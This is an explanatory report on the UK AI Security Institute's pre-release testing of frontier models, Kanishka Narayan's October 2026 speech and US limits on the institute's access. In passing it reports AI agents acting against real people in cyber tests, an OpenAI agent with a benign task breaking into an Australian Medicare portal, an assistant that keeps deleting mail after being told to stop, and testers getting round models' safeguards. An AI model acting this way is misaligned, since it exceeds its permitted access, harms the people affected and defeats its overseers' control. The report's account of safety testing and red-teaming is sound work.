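# The UK AI Security Institute's testing of frontier models and Kanishka Narayan's speech of October 2026

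## The speech of 12 October 2026 and the AI Security Institute

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for artificial intelligence, announced that scientists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing the newest and most powerful AI models from leading developers. AISI is a British government body that studies what advanced AI models can do, how they might cause serious harm and how well their built-in protections work. Narayan was speaking at Base One, Imperial College London's innovation space for "deep tech" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*).

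The announcement was news because the White House had asked American developers some weeks earlier to withhold such models, which put AISI's access to them in doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament on the same day, Narayan wrote that the government had been working with the developers and the US government to keep that access. The work had ranged from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He named one model that AISI was now evaluating, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

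Most of the other announcements concerned what Britain should do if a dangerous model, or a person using one, gets past its defences. Narayan warned that a breach of UK cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). He promised to extend a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. Officials had also started to plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Ministers would consider adding protections against AI risks to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. They would also explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders check developers' claims about their systems.

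These measures were at different stages. AISI's tests were under way, and the programme for government systems was based on two completed rounds of trials. On incidents, new law and the checking of claims, Narayan told Parliament only that the government was "developing our plans" or "considering" action, or that it would "explore" it.

Narayan is the Labour MP for Vale of Glamorgan and a Minister of State, the middle rank of British ministers. Ministers of State do not normally sit in the cabinet, but the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave him a seat. Narayan was already Minister for AI and Online Safety when he addressed company founders in February 2026 (*Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, 2026). Burnham's reorganisation of government that July moved online safety to another department.

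### The documents of 12 October

The government published four documents that day, and a reader who wants to check a claim needs to know which one to open.

The transcript of the speech, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), is the best source for the minister's reasoning and exact words. Officials published it as he delivered it, except for a party-political passage that they cut, marking the omission in brackets.

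The Cabinet Office published its press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), at 11.14 am, an hour and three quarters before the transcript went online, and seems to have worked from a draft of the speech. It wrote that Narayan "warned" of one thing and, a sentence later, that he "will argue" another. It also quoted him on Britain's "technological capabilities", where he said "technical capabilities". The difference is minor, but the transcript is safer to quote. The press release is more useful for its short, plain explanations of technical terms.

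The best source for facts and figures is the written statement to Parliament (HCWS357). A written statement is a minister's text that is put on the parliamentary record without a debate. Baroness Twycross, a junior minister, made the same statement in the House of Lords. The statement deserves more trust than a press release because ministers have a duty to correct errors in what they tell Parliament. It is also more precise. The Cabinet Office told the press that trials of AI in government had helped to fix "over a thousand" potential vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use, while Narayan gave Parliament the number, 1,352.

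AISI itself wrote the fourth document, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which Narayan promised in the speech would follow that afternoon. It covers the practices that AISI thinks developers most urgently need. The paper follows from Burnham's commitment at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Narayan tied it to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, for which Burnham has made AI a central theme.

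The paper and the speech differ in tone. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In the paper, the AI Security Institute wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, and hoped to help establish good practice that might later inform formal standards. The two positions are compatible, because AISI advises while ministers and Parliament make law. The only bill Narayan discussed is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water, so strengthening it would not necessarily place any duty on the companies that build AI models.

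### Five terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. One example is the model behind the latest version of a popular chatbot, which can draft a letter, explain a blood test and write a computer program. An email spam filter is also AI, but it is not a frontier model because it does only one job. The models that count as frontier change as the technology improves. The AI Security Institute explained in 2024 that it had concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose abilities of the day. The models it chose then would fall far short of the frontier now.

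An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An ordinary chatbot asked about a holiday suggests flights, while an agent searches the airlines' websites, compares fares, fills in the forms and pays. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), such systems now browse the internet, write and run code, work with other agents and speed up AI research. An agent becomes more dangerous as its owner gives it access to more things, because its mistakes can then go beyond wrong text to, for example, a wrong payment from the owner's bank account.

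Developers add safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, to stop their models from giving harmful help. If someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account and the chatbot declines, a safeguard has worked. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats testing safeguards as separate work from testing capabilities. A model may be able to explain how to break into the account but refuse to do so, so a tester has to find out both what the model can do and how hard it is to get past its safeguards.

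Pre-release testing means that outsiders test a model before its developer makes it available. It is like a crash test, which happens before dealers sell the car, while the maker can still change the design. But a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model, whereas Narayan had to work with developers and a foreign government to "retain" AISI's access, which suggests that AISI cannot simply demand it.

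Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to clear out an old inbox, and it starts deleting messages the owner wanted to keep. This is an ordinary error if the owner can halt it and restore the messages. It becomes a small loss of control if the assistant carries on after being told to stop and the owner cannot shut it down. The government fears the same thing on the scale of a hospital or a power network. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the government published before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, already listed loss of control beside misuse and harm to society.

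### The institute's history, size and department

AISI dates from autumn 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, made the case for state testing on 26 October in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He argued that developers were competing to build the best models fastest and did not always understand what those models might become capable of, so nobody should rely on them to assess their own models. Only governments, he said, could properly assess the risks to national security. He did not want to rush into regulation, because he doubted that anyone could write good laws for something nobody yet fully understood. The government had by then put £100 million into a taskforce to build its own expertise, and that taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept its initials.

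The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its staff test models for risks to national security and public safety, research safeguards and methods of keeping AI systems under control, and share their findings with allied governments. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies whose models it tests. Their knowledge of how developers work is useful, but they come from the same small professional community as the people whose models they test.

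Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are AISI's directors, and signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. Until shortly before the speech, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, and the government would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

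HM Treasury announced new AI funding in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) on 24 October, twelve days after the speech and ahead of the Budget. The package included an additional £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and a separate £100 million for a national laboratory that will apply AI to biological threats. The addition to AISI's funding alone is larger than the £100 million that had gone into the original taskforce by the time of Sunak's speech. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the total that the Chancellor, John Healey, set aside for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, of which AISI's £120 million is about a sixth.

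Official pages differ on which department AISI belongs to. AISI's website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and still did so on the page with the directors' letter of late November. The press release of 12 October lists the Cabinet Office and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) among its publishers, while the page with the speech lists the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

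Burnham broke up DSIT in July. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported the change on 21 July. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published the next day, states that responsibility for AI strategy, for the use of AI in the public sector and for AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office", while other departments would take over the rest of DSIT's work. Later events fit this plan. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's new post in September, and Narayan made his October statement to Parliament on its behalf. AISI is therefore part of the Cabinet Office, and its website is out of date.

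The move gives AISI's findings a shorter route to the people who decide national policy, because the Cabinet Office serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments.

### Who does what

Four bodies appear repeatedly in the announcements of 12 October. AISI is the one that examines the models. It can tell ministers and developers what it finds, but others are responsible for defending computers.

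Much of that work falls to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC advises the country on cyber security and helps organisations through serious attacks. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, and it paused the riskiest of those tests. NCSC staff then helped make the testing more secure, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI could resume most of its testing only in the week of 1 October, less than a fortnight before Narayan said that the newest models were under evaluation.

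The Government Cyber Unit has the narrower task of securing the public sector's own systems. Its experts ran the two trials that used AI to search for vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan has ordered an urgent extension of that programme.

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which Burnham created in July inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, is responsible for overall strategy. It is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, chairs it, and it reports directly to the Prime Minister. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads its staff, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August. Its remit includes safety, but the Cabinet Office also asked it to help AI benefit growth and public services. Leung is now both the taskforce's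 security adviser and AISI's vice-chair.

Suppose, for example, that AISI found that a new model could break into a type of software that many hospitals use. AISI would report this to the developer and ministers. The NCSC would advise hospitals and software suppliers on how to protect themselves, and the Government Cyber Unit would look for the same weakness in departments' systems. The taskforce would consider whether policy needed to change in response.

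The division of responsibility is much less clear for an emergency that AI agents cause by themselves. Narayan told Parliament that the government was working out its response with the NCSC, AISI and DCMS, but did not say which of them would take charge.

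## The minister's argument about security, democracy and state expertise

### From the mills to AI

Narayan opened his speech with the children who worked in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed some laws to protect them, he said, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. A factory inspectorate followed in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this a modest and insufficient beginning, but he thought it established the principle that if a new technology gives some people more power over others, the state must look after those who lose by it, which requires expert institutions as well as laws.

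He then turned to the present, which he described as the threshold of an age of "super intelligence", a usual name for AI that far exceeds human abilities. With the history removed, his argument has five steps:

1. A powerful new technology can shift power within a society and leave some people to bear the costs.
2. The government has a duty to protect those people.
3. Laws do not protect them unless the state has people who are able to apply those laws.
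4. Frontier AI is a technology of this kind, and the companies that build it should not be the only judges of its dangers.
5. The government therefore needs AI experts of its own.

The factory story supports step 3 better than step 4, on which the argument mostly depends. Mill owners knew roughly how old their workers were and how long they worked, so the reason to distrust them was self-interest. With AI there is a second reason, because developers may not know the relevant facts about their models. Sunak gave both reasons in 2023, when he said that developers should not be "marking their own homework".

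Narayan gave Parliament a quite modest version of the argument, writing that the government cannot rely "solely" on the companies to assess and manage the risks. On this view, developers' own tests still count, but the government wants a second opinion and needs staff who can form one. That position is easy to defend, and a Conservative prime minister and a Labour minister have now both defended it. It is harder to say what the government can do when the second opinion is unfavourable.

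### Two separate claims

Narayan called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power", as Woollacott reported. The first question is about harm, and the second is about who makes the decisions.

The more familiar claim, about security, is that hostile states, terrorists or criminals could use AI to attack the country. On the eve of the speech, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed reports that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's three main intelligence agencies, had warned ministers of such attacks on sensitive infrastructure. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies do not have the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

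A security threat may also arise without an enemy. In June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about spending on medicines got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Narayan described the agent's task as "benign", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026), which drew on the Guardian's report of the speech.

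The claim about democratic power is clearest when compared with the factory story. Mill owners had gained power over people who could not easily refuse the work, and Parliament intervened on the workers' side. Narayan hopes for machines that leave human beings "in charge", but it also matters which human beings those are. Today a few companies, most of them American, decide what to build, how much testing is enough and when to release the result. The people affected have not voted on any of these decisions.

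Narayan also wanted Britain to depend less on overseas technology, according to *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026). This bears on his arguments about both security and democracy, because a country that runs its hospitals on foreign systems is exposed if the supplier cuts them off, and its Parliament has less say over how those systems work.

A very safe model would give a security service little to worry about, but someone concerned with democracy might still object if the developer decided alone how hundreds of millions of people may use it. If AISI finds a dangerous weakness in a model and tells the developer in confidence, and the developer fixes it, the country is safer, but voters and Parliament have learned nothing and decided nothing. Confidential testing therefore addresses the security claim much better than the democratic one, which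 depends more on whether Parliament can see the findings and whether somebody accountable to voters can act on them.

### How far the factory analogy holds

The Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours and barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. Its inspectors could enter a mill while it was running, question people under oath and fine owners who broke the rules.

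AISI has none of the powers that prevented Lancashire mill owners from turning inspectors away. It has no legal right to see a model, so it tests by agreement. In September, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 after the White House intervened, Butcher reported.

The order of events also differs, which seems to me the bigger problem for the analogy. The mills had laws before they had inspectors, whereas Britain now has something like AI inspectors but no law that sets out how dangerous a frontier model may be. Narayan's example shows that law can fail without expertise, but the act of 1833 supplied both together, so the example gives no reason to think that expertise will succeed on its own.

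Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports an exchange in the House of Lords in June. A peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch. The peer said that some of these could have let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for legislation to let AISI delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in the UK. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch, and pointed to the advice the government had given companies about the risks.

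Anthropic may still have been right to release them, since a developer may repair a weakness after a tester reports it, or judge with good reason that the remaining risk is small. But the decision was Anthropic's. AISI could only report what it had found, whereas an inspector who found an eight-year-old working at a spinning machine could punish the owner.

The comparison is stronger in other respects. Like the factory inspectors, AISI's staff work for the state and do not depend on the profits of the companies they examine. AISI is also much better staffed for its task than the inspectorate was, since it has only a handful of leading developers to examine. Besides punishing offenders, the inspectors reported regularly on what they saw, and their reports helped to make the case for a stricter act in 1844. AISI could influence Parliament in the same way without any power of entry, provided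 that it can publish enough of what it learns.

Narayan's second comparison, with the codebreakers of Bletchley Park, fits AISI better in some ways. Like AISI, the codebreakers had no authority over anybody. They worked out what was going on and passed it to people who could act. But they did not need Germany's permission to read its messages, whereas AISI relies on developers for access to their models.

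### The message to developers

Narayan asked the companies that build the most powerful systems to listen when their own scientists warn of serious dangers and to investigate unexpected behaviour. His third request, which most newspapers reported, was "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Cabinet Office printed all three requests in full.

The first two followed recent events. Ingham noted that three former OpenAI safety researchers had accused the company of dismissing them for raising concerns. According to Carrillo, OpenAI did not tell Australian officials about the June Medicare incident until September.

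AI company leaders were partly sympathetic to the third request. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged the industry in September to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction. But it is easier to support a slowdown for everyone than to hold back one's own product, because a company that withholds a model by itself may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

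This message is also in some tension with the rest of the speech. Narayan argues for AISI on the grounds that developers should not be the sole judges of their own systems, but "adequately" is a matter of judgement, which the message leaves to the developer.

The British government has no general power to enforce the request. Neither ministers nor AISI can forbid a company to release a frontier model on the grounds that its risks are out of control, and Narayan did not announce such a power. In its paper that afternoon, AISI said it had no wish to impose requirements. Narayan did give examples of firmer action, such as a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Those measures apply to particular uses and services and do not determine whether a general-purpose model should be released.

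Ministers have some informal influence. They can criticise a company in public, warn British businesses about a model, or threaten to legislate. But they need the companies' goodwill to keep AISI's access to their models, which probably makes them reluctant to confront those companies.

A new legal power would have limits as well. Parliament could stop a company from selling a model to British customers, but could hardly stop its release in California. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because anyone with the hardware can run a copy. Narayan conceded this when he said that openly distributed, capable models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

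### The promise to legislate

Narayan said the government would use every power it had and would "legislate wherever necessary". He did not say what would make legislation necessary, or who would decide. The promise still marks a change of tone from Sunak, who treated the state's lack of understanding as a reason not to rush into regulation. Narayan presented expertise and law as tools the government would use together.

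Narayan had been more guarded three weeks earlier, when he replied to a letter about the government's approach to AI regulation from Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. In the reply, dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, and referred Byrne to his article in the Times. He wrote that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit it to any particular one.

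The vagueness may reflect disagreement within the government. Four days before the speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan was looking for a position between "boomerism" (uncritical enthusiasm) and "doomerism" (despair). He thought there was too much doomerism in Westminster, according to *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (Politics Home, 2026).

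Some press reports made the promise sound firmer than it was. Butcher relayed a Telegraph report that Narayan would announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and after the speech Muncaster's (2026) *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* said there would be amendments. Narayan told Parliament that the government was "considering" how to strengthen the regime and would consult parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

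By early December, Burnham had told MPs that he had received warnings that AI could advance beyond human control. Narayan then suggested that he was worried about the possibility of human extinction, according to *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026). This was a marked change from his complaints about doomerism two months earlier. It also makes the missing definition of "necessary" harder to excuse, since a minister who takes extinction seriously presumably has some idea of what would justify a law.

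### The G20 plan

If Britain cannot control models from abroad alone, it needs agreements with other countries. For this reason, Burnham decided to make AI a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Narayan said that no country could deal with the challenges alone, and that Britain would contribute through its capability and the trust that others place in it. AISI would have a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards, starting with its paper of that afternoon.

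The G20 presidency lets Britain set the agenda and host the meetings, but Britain cannot impose anything because the group works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force. The most plausible result is an agreed description of good practice, for instance on how to test a model before release, which each country could choose whether to write into its own rules.

Even that would need American support. Burnham had pledged at the United Nations to pursue common international safety standards, while President Trump argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves. Butcher expected the two governments to clash over regulation, even though the White House had just restored AISI's access to American models. AI companies had also recently signed a self-regulation agreement in Washington, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

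*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December by the international affairs think tank Chatham House, was more hopeful. It argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs both the United States and China on board. I would give the most weight to that condition, because the leading developers are in those two countries and a standard that neither accepts would cover few of the models that worry Narayan.

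The British government wants stronger safeguards, but it also wants the country to remain a leading destination for AI investment, as Ingham pointed out. Those aims will sometimes conflict. A common international standard would reduce the conflict, because companies could not avoid it by investing elsewhere.

### Reactions to the speech

Cyber security companies responded first, after the trade press asked them for comment. They know the field well, but they also sell the kind of protection the government was urging people to get.

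Richard Wainwright of Okta, whose software controls who can log in to a company's systems, welcomed the focus on AI security. He told Muncaster that ministers should also consider including "kill switches" in the bill, since everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue AI agents. Andy Ward of Absolute Security thought the priority should be ensuring that the bill strengthens Britain's ability to prepare for and respond to attacks. He cited his company's survey of 250 heads of information security in the UK, which found that 42 per cent of organisations had no formal cyber resilience strategy, according to Ingham. If that is roughly right, many organisations are poorly prepared for the breach that Narayan expects, whatever happens to frontier models.

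Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, praised the plans to look for threats proactively and to report incidents, but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". In Muncaster, she argued that compulsory reporting would achieve little unless organisations could see what their agents were doing in real time, because several recent breaches had come to light only months later.

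John Lucey of Cellebrite, which makes tools for digital investigations, told Ingham that autonomy was moving faster than oversight. At about the same time, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was calling for more rigorous testing of advanced models because he was concerned about banks, markets and payment systems. Bailey's call supports Narayan's case for testing but doesn't settle whether testing by agreement is enough.

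Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) later criticised the government's whole approach to AI. Its signatories, organisations and experts in human rights and technology, accused ministers of a "continued failure" to regulate AI in a way that protects people's rights. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reported on the subject two months earlier, and the government had missed the 14 November deadline to reply. The signatories wanted a bill with mandatory duties for those who develop and use AI, and an independent regulator with the power to hold them to account.

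Their main concern was with harms already happening, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, which AISI's tests of frontier models do little to address. But the letter also covers the half of Narayan's argument that his announcements mostly omitted. Someone wrongly refused housing or benefits by an automated system has a complaint about power, and needs a right to challenge the decision.

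## How the institute gets access to models before release

Narayan wants AISI to give the government a second opinion on frontier models, but AISI can form one before release only if the developer gives it access. Leading developers do so voluntarily, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In the summer and autumn of 2026, it became clear that a developer's consent might not be enough, because nearly all the models AISI most wants to test are American and the US government had views on who should have access to them.

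### What the agreements provide

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, about three months after it was founded. It has since described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models (September 2025), a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a partnership with Microsoft (May 2026). Such a memorandum records what both sides intend to do and normally creates no legal duty.

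A tester needs time above all. The clearest example of the time involved comes from another outside tester, SecureBio, an American non-profit that studies biological risks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave it access to the model on 26 October. SecureBio sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions close to the final product on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days to do its work, and OpenAI had four days to act on the final report. AISI's terms may be different, but it too must report before the launch for its findings to change what the developer releases.

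Testers also need versions of the model that the public never gets. OpenAI gave SecureBio some versions with all the finished product's protections, one with the separate biological content filters switched off, and one with neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards. By comparing them, SecureBio could see which layer of protection was responsible for a refusal. It found that an early version without the filters rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full protections had refused all along, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the weakness.

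AISI gets similar versions, at least from OpenAI. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested those two models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. But AISI pointed out that such results do not describe the product customers use.

Some developers also let AISI examine their internal systems. AISI's Control Red Team, which attacks safety measures to find their weak points, has worked on monitoring systems that frontier AI companies run internally and that ordinary customers cannot access.

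In return, developers get expert testing from a government-backed body. By the end of 2025, AISI was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Developers can also publish AISI's findings beside their own, which probably makes their safety claims more credible to customers and other governments.

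But the developer decides which models to share, in which versions and for how long, and whether to delay a launch if the tests go badly. The exchange in the House of Lords in June was about Anthropic's use of this freedom to launch two models after AISI had found ways round their safeguards. A developer can also stop sharing. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, described AISI's earlier access as "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspected, of the US government.

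### Joint testing with CAISI

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The partnership's public high point came that year, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

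Between January and late October 2026, AISI announced only one joint evaluation with CAISI on its blog, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The two bodies found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The finding was useful to both governments, which want to know how far behind Chinese models are, but the evaluation did not require them to agree on who should see an unreleased American model.

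The British and American governments have separate agreements for testing American models. In May, the US government announced testing deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had already formed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and had since updated their terms. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day as the US deals. That spring, it published separate evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two governments may well compare results in private, but in 2026 they seem mostly to have tested American models in parallel.

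Parallel testing works well unless one government insists on finishing its own tests before the other may start. The second government may then have no time left to test before release, which was the main issue in September.

### American limits on foreign access

The US government had begun to restrict foreign access to the strongest models three months earlier. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals inside and outside the United States away from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Department of Commerce was concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic had to disable the models. Legion, a legal technology company, went to court on 23 June because its software developers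 in Canada had lost access.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a system for checking users' nationality, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations. Fiona Phillips, an AI and data lawyer, told SC Media UK that the order was unusual because it came with little notice. Export controls on goods such as computer chips generally set out the restrictions in advance, so companies can plan for them.

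The administration used requests as well as orders. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, based on one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

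President Trump had signed an executive order that same month for a "voluntary process", in which developers would share models with the US government 30 days before wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing system. But OpenAI executives said at a briefing in late June that the process did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Developers therefore had to judge for themselves how free they were to refuse a White House request.

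US officials met technology companies on 4 August to settle the details of a security review before release. The review would cover only "closed" models, which their developers tightly control, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported. Later that month, two unnamed people told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations to which they gave their most capable cyber models. The White House still called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

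By the end of August, the US government had a good deal of control over who could use the most powerful American models, and it exercised much of it informally. AISI is part of an allied government, but for these purposes it is a foreign organisation.

### The exclusion from Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which drew on the Financial Times, this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its testing before release. Mythos 5.1 is a specialist model for cyber security and the life sciences with looser safeguards than usual, so Anthropic offered it only to approved partners.

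All the partners were American. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to expand access to other "domestic and international partners" as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic. It told the press that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That was probably true, but the Cabinet Office did not answer the question about Mythos 5.1.

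It is unclear who decided to exclude AISI. Butcher wrote that a White House order to American companies had prompted Anthropic to restrict access. There is some doubt about this because the press did not report the order until 24 September, more than three weeks after the launch, though the White House may have made its wishes known earlier. The August reports about approved partners suggest a simpler explanation, that Anthropic could give Mythos 5.1 only to organisations the US government had cleared, and AISI was not among them. Anthropic may also have been acting cautiously after its experience in June.

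AISI was only partly cut off. It had tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. OpenAI classed Astra's cyber abilities as "critical", the top level in its own safety framework, so American concern about powerful cyber models did not always stop AISI from testing them.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. It was also one of the two offices behind the June request about GPT-5.6.

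Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to these launches and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld from AISI within a month. Neither company confirmed this account.

Washington gave three reasons of varying quality. The most serious was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). There is some sense in this, because a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities will find them in American government software too, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model,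 or what it finds, could leak.

This reason supports a head start for the United States much better than it supports keeping AISI out, because Britain uses much of the same software and has the same interest in repairing it early. The length of the head start also matters, since even a tester as quick as SecureBio needed 18 days. If the American review took the full 30 days envisaged in the June executive order, and the developer launched the model as soon as it ended, AISI would have no time to test the model before release.

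A senior official also told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to interpret, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch only three weeks earlier. That test would be consistent with a policy of American review first, if the Americans had already finished reviewing Astra, but not with a ban on British testing.

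The third reason was political. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). AISI is an allied government's national body, so the description does not fit it well. But Burnham had just called at the United Nations for common international standards, which AISI's findings could well influence. Officials in Washington who dislike foreign regulation may have seen little difference between AISI and a "globalist" organisation.

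Much of this account depends on anonymous sources, including the senior American official and the British official who confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to one of the two outlets, and the White House did not respond to either. The main fact still seems reliable, because sources in both governments confirmed it and Narayan later told Parliament that he had been working to keep AISI's access. The reported reasons are less certain, because most of them come from one official.

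### The talks and the reversal

Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Ministers preferred to negotiate with the developers and the US government at the same time, and did not accuse Washington of anything in public.

In the talks at Dumfries House and the United Nations, the developers could offer access to their models and support for AISI in Washington, while the US government could offer to withdraw its request. Burnham and Trump met at the UN on 22 September, but it is unclear whether they discussed AISI. If they did, they did not settle the matter, since Politico's report appeared two days later.

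The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access. According to Butcher, the newspaper credited Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying. Most other coverage repeated the Telegraph's report. Reuters asked representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but received no immediate reply, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

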